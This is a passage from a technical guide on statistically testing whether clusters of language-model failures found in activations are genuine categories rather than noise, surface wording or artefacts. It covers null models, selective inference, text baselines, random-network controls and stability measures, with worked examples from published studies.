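The simulated points are spread evenly over a box that covers the real data. The investigator picks the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for simulation error. Unlike the silhouette, the gap is defined for k = 1, so the method can return one group. Splitting the 200 normal draws in two reduces W to about 36% of its original value, compared with 25% for evenly spread points. The gap therefore falls by about 0.37 between k = 1 and k = 2, and the method correctly returns one group.

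SigClust is a significance test for data with more dimensions than items. Its null model is a single normal distribution. Its score, the cluster index, is the sum of squares within clusters after the best split into two, divided by the total sum of squares. Lower values mean tighter clusters. The test has four steps.

1. Estimate the variance of the real data along each principal direction. Rotating the data does not change the index, so the test needs only these variances.
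2. Correct the small ones. With 1,000 failures and 4,096 dimensions, most of the estimated variances are zero, so SigClust estimates a level of background noise and raises anything below it to that level.
3. Simulate many datasets from a normal distribution with these variances, split each with k-means and calculate its index.
4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated indices that are at least as low as the real one.

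For the 200 draws, the real index and the simulated ones would all be around 0.36, so the test would find nothing unusual.

A low p-value from SigClust means that a single normal distribution fits the data badly, but the data may still have no separate groups. An evenly spaced line of 1,000 points has an index of 0.25. Simulated normal samples of that size almost never have an index that low, so SigClust would reject its null model even though the line has no gaps. The same could happen with the single horn-like shape that Mao and colleagues found. Several null models are therefore worth trying, including flat or curved ones that resemble the data but have no gaps.

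The simulated data must also go through every step applied to the real data, including PCA and any search for the best k. For Goudarzi and colleagues' maths solutions, the fair test compares the silhouette from the real data with the best silhouette that the same search finds in each simulated dataset.

A permutation test doesn't require the investigator to specify a distribution. The investigator shuffles each column of the data separately across items, which preserves the values in each column but destroys the relationships between columns, and then clusters the shuffled data. If the real data score better, the columns are related, but this can also happen within a single group. For example, two measurements from a single normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9 form an elongated cloud. Splitting that cloud in two gives a cluster index of about 0.40, compared with about 0.68 after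 shuffling (lower is better). With a few hundred items, the permutation test would report strong clustering in data that have no clusters.

### Selective inference

Selective inference still compares the groups' means, but corrects the p-value because the same data were used to form the groups. Gao and colleagues assume that two clusters have the same true mean. They then calculate how often, among datasets in which the algorithm would find the same two clusters, the centres would be at least as far apart as in the real data. To make this manageable, they hold everything fixed except the distance between the two clusters.

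1. Slide the clusters towards or away from each other along the line that joins their centres, without changing their shapes.
2. Find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. For hierarchical clustering, the researchers derived formulas that make it unnecessary to rerun the algorithm at every distance.
3. Take the distribution that the distance would have for two groups chosen in advance, and discard the distances at which the clusters do not come back.
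4. Calculate what share of the remaining distribution lies at or beyond the observed distance. That share is the p-value.

In one of the paper's examples, the cluster centres are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would find the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The observed distance of 4 must therefore be large relative to other distances above 2.8, not relative to zero.

The split at zero shows how much this can change. For two groups of 100 chosen in advance, the difference between the means would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the observed difference of 1.596 is 11 times that. But if the number closest to zero is 0.006 away from it, the groups can move only 0.012 closer together, to a difference of 1.584, before a number crosses zero and the split changes. A difference of 1.596 is not unusual among differences of 1.584 or more, so the selective p-value is about 0.38.

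Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. Their version considers only datasets on which every step of the algorithm, including the intermediate ones, would assign the items as it did on the original data. This makes the calculation feasible, but it can make real differences harder to detect.

Both methods assume normally distributed noise with a known covariance, but nobody knows the covariance for activations. If it is estimated from the clustered data, the test may miss real groups because the distance between them inflates the estimate. Chen and Gao's 2026 method avoids this problem by testing a stricter null hypothesis, that all items in the two clusters share one mean. It holds the sample covariance of these items fixed and resamples the rest of their arrangement, whose distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on the true covariance. Only resampled datasets that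 return the same clusters count towards the p-value.

This removes one obstacle to using selective inference on activations, but others remain. The two clusters together must contain more items than there are dimensions, so an investigator with 1,000 failures would first have to reduce the 4,096 dimensions, preferably by projecting onto PCA directions computed from separate data. Chen and Gao also assume that the items are independent, an assumption that ten answers to the same question would violate.

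A test can correctly reject the null hypothesis that two clusters have equal means even if there is no gap between them. If the activations are spread evenly along a scale of difficulty, the easier and harder halves have different means, so the test may well reject the null hypothesis.

### Telling categories from a continuum

If two clusters are separate categories, there should be fewer failures between their centres than near them. The most direct check is to look along the line that joins the centres. With c₁ and c₂ as the centres, a failure with activation vector x has the position

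(x − c₁) · (c₂ − c₁) / |c₂ − c₁|²

which is 0 at the first centre and 1 at the second. A histogram of these positions should have two humps (modes) if the groups are separate and one if k-means has cut through a single cloud. For the 200 normal draws, the histogram has one hump, with its peak exactly where the split was.

The line has to come from the discovery set and the positions from the confirmation set, because with many dimensions, using the same data for both can produce a histogram with two humps even from noise. If you randomly split 1,000 vectors of pure noise in 4,096 independent dimensions into two halves, each vector pulls the centre of its own half slightly towards itself, and these small pulls add up over thousands of dimensions. Along the line between the two centres, the halves form humps about two standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, with a clear valley between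 them. New noise vectors would form a single hump on the same line. Activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect is weaker for them but still present.

The mode test is a good use of fresh data because it does not need labels. A common version is the dip test, which measures the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the positions and the closest cumulative distribution with only one hump. It then compares this distance with those for samples from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution has no valley, but its samples can appear to have one by chance more easily than samples from a normal distribution.

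The test must include the failures that fit neither cluster well. Density-based algorithms can leave many of these out as noise, and dropping them could create the valley that the test is meant to detect. The investigator can avoid this by assigning every failure in the confirmation set to its nearest centre and keeping all those assigned to either of the two clusters. The choice of questions can also create a valley. If they were all either very easy or very hard, the middle of the scale would be empty.

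Data with a single hump can still come from two separate groups. Two equally large normal groups with the same spread produce two humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At 2.5 standard deviations, the valley is only 13% lower than the peaks, which is hard to detect with a few hundred failures. So if the dip test doesn't detect more than one hump in a small sample, the investigator can say that the data give no reason to prefer categories to a continuum, but not that they rule categories out.

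### *FailureScope*'s permutation test

*FailureScope* found its clusters mainly from the test results of 18 models, not from activations. It grouped 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed into 25 clusters, with an average silhouette of 0.119. Since that is low, the study used a permutation test to argue that it was not due to chance. The test used a rerun of the clustering, which gave 23 clusters and a silhouette of 0.140. Each model's results were shuffled across tasks 1,000 times, and the silhouette was recalculated each time. The shuffled silhouettes averaged −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

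The test kept the cluster labels fixed. These labels were fitted to the real data, and the shuffled data were never clustered again. By the same test, the 200 normal draws would count as two groups. With the draws labeled "lower half" and "upper half", t is 19, but shuffling the numbers among those labels gives a t near 0. According to *FailureScope*, clustering the data again after each shuffle would have taken too much computing without changing the conclusion. But without that step, the test cannot show that the tasks form separate groups.

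Clustering the shuffled data again would make the test fairer, but it still wouldn't rule out a continuum. Some tasks are harder than others, so models tend to fail the same ones. Shuffling each model's results separately destroys that pattern, so the real data could do better than the shuffled data even if the tasks differed only in difficulty. The published test does establish that the labels follow real relationships among the models' failures.

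The silhouette also depended heavily on how the study handled missing results. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, which left 55% of the table empty. Filling each gap with the model's average gave the silhouette of 0.119 and 25 clusters, while filling the gaps with zeros gave 0.774 and ten clusters. One likely reason is that whole benchmarks were missing, so tasks from the same benchmark received the same block of artificial values. Because the silhouette changed this much without any new data, it is a poor measure of how separate the failures are in this study.

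A high silhouette can be just as uninformative. *FailureScope* found six clusters in 363 multi-turn conversations, with a silhouette of 0.92. The clustering used only whether each of five models passed or failed, so there were 32 possible patterns. Many conversations therefore had identical vectors, including a cluster of 162 that every model failed. When all the vectors in a cluster are identical, each item has a silhouette of 1 because its distance to the others in the cluster is 0.

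### Tight clusters of broken instructions

In a small exploratory experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, activations seemed to cluster more tightly when the model failed than when it succeeded. The experiment used 26 long dialogues, of which 14 tested an instruction never to use contractions and 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. The categories "broke" and "held" were imposed rather than found by clustering, but clustering then divided the broken dialogues into three groups with a silhouette of 0.606. The compliant dialogues had a silhouette of only 0.209. The suggested explanation was that a model can comply in many ways, but its failures fall into a few tightly clustered internal states.

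The three groups contained 16, 4 and 1 dialogues, and the researcher acknowledged that this was mostly one mode with outliers. Outliers alone can produce a high silhouette. If 20 points are all 1 unit from each other and a 21st is 5 units from all of them, putting the 21st in its own cluster gives an average silhouette of 0.76. The comparison with compliance is also shaky, because only five dialogues held to the end and neither score was compared with a null model. Simulating a single group of 21 and a single group of 5, then clustering each in the same way, would show how much the two silhouettes would differ by chance.

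The experiment also found that 20 of the 21 failures began abruptly rather than gradually, most often around turn 10. But it sampled activations only every fifth turn, so a change that took three or four turns would look just as sudden. Even a truly abrupt start would not be evidence for separate categories, because a single kind of failure can start abruptly and two kinds can both develop slowly.

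### Subtypes of depression

Psychiatrists have had much the same argument about depression, using brain measurements instead of a model's activations. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) looked for subtypes among 220 patients. They used brain scans to calculate about 33,000 measures of how closely the activity of two brain regions rose and fell together. They kept the measures that correlated with symptoms and combined them into two scores, one related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety. Hierarchical clustering on these scores produced four subtypes.

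The researchers chose four clusters partly because that number gave the highest ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them. But some number of clusters will always have the highest ratio, even in data without groups. As further evidence, the subtypes predicted which patients responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain. The researchers also used the brain measures to assign patients left out of the clustering to subtypes, and found similar symptom profiles. Because these patients' symptoms weren't used in the assignment, this supports a real link between brain measures and symptoms. However, two continuous scores could produce the same link without any subtypes.

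In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to 187 other patients with depression, anxiety or both, and added the missing comparison with a single group. They repeatedly drew 187 simulated patients from one normal distribution, using the covariance estimated from the two brain scores. They clustered each sample in the same way and recorded the best silhouette and the best variance ratio. In the real data, three clusters scored highest, with a silhouette of 0.34 and a variance ratio of 109. Neither value was unusually high for data from a single group (p = 0.19 and p = 0.45).

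A more basic problem was that the scores did not generalize to new patients. The first brain score had a correlation of 0.99 with the matching symptom score in the data used to construct them, but the correlation averaged 0.07 in held-out patients. The researchers had searched more than 37,000 brain measures and kept the 150 that correlated best with symptoms, so a near-perfect correlation in the same patients was expected. When they shuffled the symptoms among patients and repeated the whole selection, correlations were usually just as high. An investigator who selects SAE features because they correlate with failure, and then clusters on those features, needs to run the same shuffling check.

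This doesn't refute the original subtypes, because Dinga and colleagues did not reanalyse the original data, and their patients were less severely ill and had answered a different questionnaire. With 187 patients, the test could also have missed groups that overlap. They concluded that the original evidence did not make any number of subtypes more likely than none. They also argued that continuous scores would be more useful to doctors, because with subtypes a tiny change in a patient's scores could move the predicted chance of responding to treatment from, say, 80% to 20%.

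Members of the original team tested this again in *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024), using 328 patients, some from the first study, and a method less prone to overfitting. They again found four clusters on two scores, and the clustering was stronger than when they shuffled the symptom data (p = 0.004). Shuffling breaks the link between brain and symptoms, but it does not simulate a continuous cloud with the shape of the real one, so a continuum remains possible. Dunlop and colleagues write that patients were "not distributed into markedly discrete subgroups". The clustering was no longer significant when they added a third score, or when they clustered the brain measures without using symptoms. The continuous score for loss of pleasure predicted which patients recovered after stimulation, so doctors could use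 that information without dividing patients into four groups.

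## Ruling out topic, length and wording

Even a wide gap between two clusters of failures may come from the texts' subject, format or length, or from the token position at which the activations are read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites two examples of how easily such properties can be mistaken for signs of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues found that probes meant to detect a mode of reasoning were detecting the format of the task. Ma and colleagues examined SAE features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Between 45% and 90% of these features also became active when a few typical tokens were added to text without reasoning.

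A difference in topic can make two clusters seem to need different repairs. In an invented example, clusters A and B are equally large, and a remedy fixes 60% of the failures in A and 40% in B. But 75% of A's failures are on code questions and 25% on history questions, while B has the reverse mix.

| | Code | History | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in cluster A | 70% | 30% | 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% |
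| Fixed in cluster B | 70% | 30% | 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% |

Within each subject, the remedy works equally well in both clusters, so knowing a question's cluster as well as its subject doesn't help predict how well the remedy will work.

### Measuring the overlap with surface properties

The simplest control is to list the surface properties of every failure and check how strongly each is associated with the clusters. The list should include the source dataset, subject, language, question and answer lengths, any special formatting, and the token at which the investigator read the activations. For a categorical property, such as subject, the adjusted Rand index measures its agreement with the clusters. For a numerical property, such as length, the investigator can calculate the share of its variance that lies between clusters.

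A property with a low score can still explain the difference between clusters. In the invented example, the adjusted Rand index between cluster and subject is only 0.25, yet subject accounts for the entire 20-point difference. These scores are better for deciding which properties need further controls than for ruling any out.

Researchers sometimes choose the number of clusters in a way that makes the clusters match task type. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) clustered 700 written descriptions of failures by teams of AI agents, using the words in the descriptions rather than activations. It used 16 clusters, the smallest number at which each cluster had one dominant family of tasks. Because this rule tied the clusters to task type, any difference between clusters from different families could be a difference between tasks.

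*FailureScope*, by contrast, reports that 86.7% of its clusters contain tasks from at least two benchmarks. This is a weak check, because a cluster with 49 tasks from one benchmark and one from another would pass. Comparing each cluster's mix of benchmarks with the mix in the whole dataset would be more informative.

### Predicting the cluster from the text

The clusters may follow a property that nobody thought to list. To look for one, the investigator can train a classifier to predict each failure's cluster from the text alone. The usual choice is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF counts the words in each text and gives less weight to words that appear in most texts, and the regression then learns a weight for each word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four inputs when predicting which prompts were unsafe: single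 words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. The character sequences worked best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds counts of digits, commas and capitalised words, among other features.

Researchers often score such classifiers by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

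For imposed categories, it is useful to compare a probe on the activations with a text classifier. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* required a probe to beat the best baseline that did not use activations by a preset margin of 0.05. One probe separated problems the model could not solve from problems where a single step ruined a solution that could still have succeeded. It scored 0.721 against the best baseline's 0.666 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.667 against 0.618 in the 4-billion-parameter model, so it met the margin only in the larger model.

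The baseline a probe is compared with has to be strong. In the same study, a probe predicting whether an answer was right scored 0.81 in both models. A classifier built from many small decision trees, using eleven features of the text, scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe did not beat it by the required margin. The probe would have done so against a logistic regression on the same features, which scored only 0.75 and 0.74. Even a rule with little or no learning can be hard to beat. In the smaller model, guessing that the fatal step in a solution came a fixed fraction of the way through was accurate to within two steps 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a trained probe.

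The advantage of activation probes over text classifiers varies a lot. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two at detecting answers that flatter the user. A classifier using word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUC for a Gemma model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), activations scored 0.97 at distinguishing positive from negative sentiment, while word counts scored 0.83 because they miss sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both kinds of classifier on synthetic conversations and found that the one based on word statistics did much worse on other datasets.

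For discovered clusters, comparing a text classifier with one that sees the activations is meaningless. The algorithm built the clusters from the activations, so the test is circular and the classifier that sees them will nearly always do better. The useful measure is how well the text alone predicts the cluster. An AUC of 0.95 on new questions means the clusters mostly sort texts by their wording, while 0.60 means simple wording explains little.

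How to interpret the classifier's success also depends on what text it is given. If the question alone predicts the cluster, the grouping was largely determined before the model made any mistake. If the classifier succeeds only when the answer is included, it may be detecting the error itself, since a model that loses track of a quantity will write different things from one that lacks a fact.

Removing obvious keywords from the questions is not enough to rule out wording. Word counts treat "grief" and "mourning" as unrelated, so they can miss a shared subject. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a richer baseline, in which each word has one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a passage ignores their order and involves no language model. These averages still distinguished each of twelve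 emotions from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories written under instructions never to name the character's emotion. They also separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88.

No text baseline can completely rule out topic, length or wording as the explanation for a cluster. A model's activations are computed from its input text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle predict any cluster. If a simple classifier can predict the cluster, a simple explanation is likely, but subtler differences of subject or style may still explain a cluster that it fails to predict.

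### The reward-informed SAE

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, text baselines changed the interpretation of a result about good and bad reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) started with solutions from reinforcement learning, each with a reward score between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with scores of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with scores of at most 0.5 as bad. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. Because reward scores defined the two classes, the silhouette score here measures how well those classes separate, not the quality of a discovered partition.

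With all the features, the silhouette score was 0.005, or practically no separation between the classes. When the researchers kept only the features that individually separated the classes and mapped them with UMAP, the score rose to 0.79. They point out that they measured this separation on the same data they had used to choose the features.

A TF-IDF classifier using only the text reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three structural cues alone reached 0.70: the solution's length, whether it closed its reasoning block, and whether it put a final answer in a box. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Length alone reached only 0.60, although the median good solution was nearly three times as long as the median bad one.

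The researchers also tried a generic SAE that others had trained on ordinary text from the same model. Its features did not separate the classes. The silhouette was 0.012 with all the features, and only 0.02 after the researchers picked the 50 features that differed most between the classes and applied UMAP. The silhouette of 0.79 therefore depended on training the SAE on this set of solutions. An SAE trained on similar solutions without the reward filter would show whether the filter mattered, but the researchers left that for later.

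Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, not how good the reasoning is. The evidence that wording can separate the classes is strong, but the evidence that completeness explains the separation is weaker. The score of 0.70 varied by 0.20 between cross-validation folds, and the text classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and the words that mark structure and answers. The results also come from single runs. Still, this evidence does not justify calling the selected features "reasoning features".

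### Comparing failures that match

The most direct way to control for a suspected property is to hold it constant. The investigator divides the failures into strata, such as short code questions and long code questions, and compares the clusters within each. In the invented example, this made the difference between A and B disappear. If the remedy had corrected 80% of the code failures in A and 60% in B, the clusters would have provided information beyond the question's subject.

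Stratifying by several properties soon leaves too few failures in each stratum. An alternative is to match each failure in A with one in B from the same dataset, with a similar question and length, and compare only these pairs. A regression can adjust for many properties at once, but it relies on assumptions about how they combine.

Adjusting for factors such as length can greatly shrink the difference between two kinds of failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* measured how often a probe mistook wrong answers for right ones. In the larger model, it did so for 81.5% of failures with a single fatal step and 46.6% of failures that had remained recoverable throughout, a difference of 35 percentage points. Adjusting for difficulty, length, the position of the answer and the model's initial chance of success reduced the difference to 12.5 points. In the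 smaller model, the difference fell from 22 points to 3.7, below the 8 points that the study had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

The investigator should also cluster the failures again within each stratum. If the code failures alone split the same way as before, subject did not create the split. A quicker method is to subtract each subject's average vector from the vectors of its failures, then cluster the results. This does not remove differences in how each subject's vectors are spread around their average, so subject can still affect the clusters.

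Barenholtz's results show why the comparison within groups matters. Probes on Llama-2 predicted the locations of places and the dates of historical figures better than averaged word vectors did. But the probes were better mostly at choosing the right country or century. Within a country or century, both methods ordered the items poorly.

Stratification fails if the clusters barely overlap on the property. If cluster A contains only code questions and cluster B only history questions, no stratum includes both, and no statistical adjustment can separate the subject from the kind of failure. The investigator then has to collect history questions that produce the suspected code failure, or code questions that produce the suspected history failure. The number of failures that remained after matching is also worth reporting, because a result from 50 matched failures may not hold for the other 950.

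Holding too much fixed can hide a real category. A model that gets stuck in a loop writes long answers, so comparing only answers of equal length would remove much of the evidence for looping. Properties of the question are safer to hold fixed because the failure cannot have caused them. For properties of the answer, it is best to report results with and without holding them fixed.

### Clustering the successes

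Besides assigning correct answers to the failures' clusters, the investigator can cluster the correct answers with the same settings and assign each failure to the cluster with the nearest centre. Before doing so, the investigator needs to subtract each set's own average, to remove any difference common to all failures. A high adjusted Rand index between these assignments and the original clusters means that the failures divide in much the same way as the correct answers.

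The clusters can still be useful despite this result. Goudarzi and colleagues' clusters, which mixed right and wrong solutions, seemed to group solutions by their approach to a problem, and each approach could go wrong in its own way. But showing that the faults are separate would then require comparing failures with successes inside each group. The investigator should also compare failure rates between groups. If 40% of the answers in one group are wrong and 5% in another, the grouping gives some information about where the model fails, though not about how it fails.

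### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights still gives similar vectors to texts that share many words, so clusters can form in its activations before it has learned anything. To measure this effect, the investigator runs the same questions and answers, including the trained model's mistakes, through a copy of the network with random weights, keeping the layer, token position and clustering settings the same. If the clusters match the original ones, neither the trained model's knowledge nor its faults were needed to produce them.

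*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, with the standard analysis of the time, found "activity" related to human emotions. In the proposed test, the investigator calculates the same score for the trained network and for B random ones. If r of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

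p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, by training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the randomised copies. If the researchers had compared the probes only with chance, both results would have looked like evidence that BERT had learned something.

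Random networks can even yield features with convincing names. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports on SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of those models. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers measured how well the description identified where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. But features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. This is another reason to list the tokens behind each cluster before naming it.

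Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They held parts of an SAE at or near random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single feature had to identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. In the best of them, the feature directions could still move some way from their random starting values. SAEs with completely fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstructing activations and at changing one fact without disturbing others. But with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any category by chance, including a category of failure.

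Randomly rotating the activations is no use as a baseline for k-means, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so produces the same clusters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it as a less computationally demanding alternative to randomising the network. Heap and colleagues include a stricter version of the randomised network, which keeps the learned vectors for individual tokens and randomises everything else.

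Finding clearer clusters in a trained network than in a random one is only weak evidence that the clusters are categories of failure. Training teaches a model to distinguish code from history, so clusters that follow subject may well be much clearer in the trained network too. Comparing with a random network can reveal groupings that don't depend on learning, but it can't replace the comparison within subjects.

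### The GPT-2 "keys" audit

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) combined several of these controls. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". It got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then compared the activity of 24,576 SAE features between the sentences it got right and those it got wrong. As in the reward-informed study, they contrasted labelled classes and did not look for clusters among the failures.

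One feature stood out because its average activity was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys, so the obvious explanation was that the model had confused household keys with encryption keys, and that this had disrupted its choice of name.

The feature was in fact tracking a word. In 45 of the prompts, the object that changed hands was "the keys", and the feature was almost silent on all the others. The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). A text baseline that checks only whether a prompt contains "the keys" would have an AUC of

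(1 + 42/61 − 3/239) / 2 ≈ 0.838

The feature's AUC was 0.839, so it added practically nothing to the word.

The researchers next removed the feature's contribution from the activations at every token. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This counts against the feature being the cause by itself, though the cause could still lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features.

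They also repeated the audit with five seeds for generating the prompts. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but the feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. Ranking first is a rather strict test, because the ten strongest features in the original run were nearly tied, and all the features that ranked first in the other runs were among them. Most likely, many features carry the same information about the word, and chance decides which one ranks first.

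Most of what looked like a general profile of failure came from one word, "keys". Without the prompts containing it, the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes dropped from 146 to five. Part of the drop is due to sample size, since only 19 failures remained. But the largest difference also fell, from 2.93 standard deviations to 1.40, which sample size alone would not explain.

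### Telling a trigger from a confound

These controls may reject real categories of failure, because a surface property can trigger a distinct mechanism. If the word "keys" triggers a faulty mechanism in GPT-2 that no other word triggers, then failures on "keys" prompts are a real category, even though a text classifier will predict them perfectly. Likewise, a model that stops before giving an answer has failed in a particular way, even though the missing answer box is easy to see.

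The objection is sound, so a strong text baseline cannot refute a failure category, though it does show that the activations have not yet provided evidence for one. Four further tests can help separate a trigger from a confound.

| Test | If the property is only a confound | If it triggers a distinct mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Change the property and leave the rest of the question alone | The cluster changes, but the failure rate does not | Both change |
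| Compare failures and successes that share the property | Their activations look alike | Their activations differ where the fault occurs |
| Look for the same internal state without the property | It is absent | Other triggers may produce it too |
| Keep the property but reverse the internal change | The failures remain | The failures become rarer |

In the "keys" audit, the first test clearly showed that the word itself makes GPT-2 small fail at this task. The program that wrote the prompts chose the object at random, so the comparison between objects was close to a controlled experiment. None of the other seven objects had a failure rate above 16.2%.

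The feature does badly on the second test. It was active on three successful prompts, and three successful prompts contained "the keys", which suggests that it responded to the word whether or not the model failed. Three successes are too few to search for an internal difference, but a researcher could easily generate thousands more "keys" prompts and compare the successes with the failures. The third test would use other words that have a second, technical meaning. If they caused the same error and the same internal state, the category would no longer depend on a single word.

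The fourth test requires an intervention, and removing one feature at one layer did not reduce the failures. The audit therefore found a real trigger but not the mechanism it sets off. Knowing the trigger is still enough for anyone who uses this task as a benchmark to report the "keys" prompts separately.

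## Checking stability across samples, prompts and seeds

After finding two clusters of failures, an investigator will want to know whether repeating the analysis would find them again. That depends on what changes between the two analyses. Within a single model, five things can change, and agreement between the results means something different for each.

| What changes | What stays the same | What agreement supports |
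|---|---|---|
| Clustering seed, which sets the starting centres of k-means | Failures and their activations | The algorithm has one solution for these data, not several |
| Sample of failures | The pool of answers to draw from | The clusters do not hinge on a few particular failures |
| Text-generation seed | Prompts | The clusters do not hinge on which words the model happened to sample |
| Prompts | Model, task and clustering procedure | The clusters extend to other questions of the same sort |
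| SAE training seed | Model, failures and clustering procedure | The clusters do not hinge on one learned dictionary |

A claim about how the model fails in general has to be tested on new prompts, because people will apply the categories to questions that nobody has yet asked the model. Rerunning k-means with 100 different seeds is faster, since each seed takes seconds to try while new prompts have to be written and the answers graded, but it doesn't show that the categories hold for new prompts.

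### The adjusted Rand index

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index gets around this by counting pairs of items. Let T₁ and T₂ be the numbers of pairs that each partition puts together, T the number that both put together, and N the number of all pairs. If the labels were random but the cluster sizes stayed the same, both partitions would put T₁T₂/N pairs together on average. The index is

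ARI = (T − T₁T₂/N) / ((T₁ + T₂)/2 − T₁T₂/N)

Suppose two runs each divide 100 failures into clusters of 50, with these overlaps:

| | Run 2, cluster A | Run 2, cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, cluster A | 40 | 10 |
| Run 1, cluster B | 10 | 40 |

A group of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the four cells contain 780, 45, 45 and 780 pairs, and T = 1,650. Each run puts 2 × 1,225 = 2,450 pairs together, out of N = 4,950. Chance would give 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950 ≈ 1,213, so

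ARI = (1,650 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) ≈ 0.35

The index is only 0.35, even though the two runs agree on 80% of the failures, because random labels would already agree on about half. For two equal clusters, the index is roughly (2a − 1)², where a is the share of failures on which the runs agree. Agreement on 90% gives 0.64, and 95% gives 0.81.

The adjusted Rand index can stay high even when a small cluster is lost. For example, a first run might sort 1,000 failures into clusters of 480, 480 and 40. A second run might return clusters of the same sizes, but split the original 40 failures evenly between the two large clusters and form a new small cluster from 20 failures out of each original large one. The two small clusters then have no failures in common, yet the index is 0.85.

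### Scoring each cluster under resampling

Scoring every cluster separately would expose that loss. The usual score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. The small cluster's best match in the second run scores 20/500 = 0.04, while the big clusters score 460/500 = 0.92. In the example with 100 failures, both clusters score 40/60 = 0.67.

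Hennig's bootstrap method applies this score to resampled data.

1. Draw as many failures as there are in the original set, with replacement. Some failures appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Cluster the drawn failures with the original settings.
3. For each original cluster, take the members that are in the draw, find the new cluster most similar to them, and record the Jaccard similarity.
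4. Repeat this about 100 times and average the scores for each cluster.

R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's software, suggests that a stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. An average between 0.6 and 0.75 may indicate a pattern, but which items belong to it is doubtful. Clusters below 0.6 are not trustworthy. An average of 0.67 would therefore suggest a pattern, but an investigator could not rely on the cluster label of any one failure.

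The draw should consist of whole prompt families, not individual answers, as with the split into discovery and confirmation sets. Otherwise a cluster of answers to a single question would reappear in almost every draw and look highly stable.

### Assigning held-out failures by a fixed rule

A stricter check uses failures left out of the original clustering. The investigator clusters the discovery set, fixes a rule for assigning new failures to those clusters, and applies it to the confirmation set. The investigator also clusters the confirmation set from scratch, then compares the two sets of labels with the adjusted Rand index. This comparison can fail, unlike a test for differences between groups that the rule itself created, because the new clustering does not use the rule.

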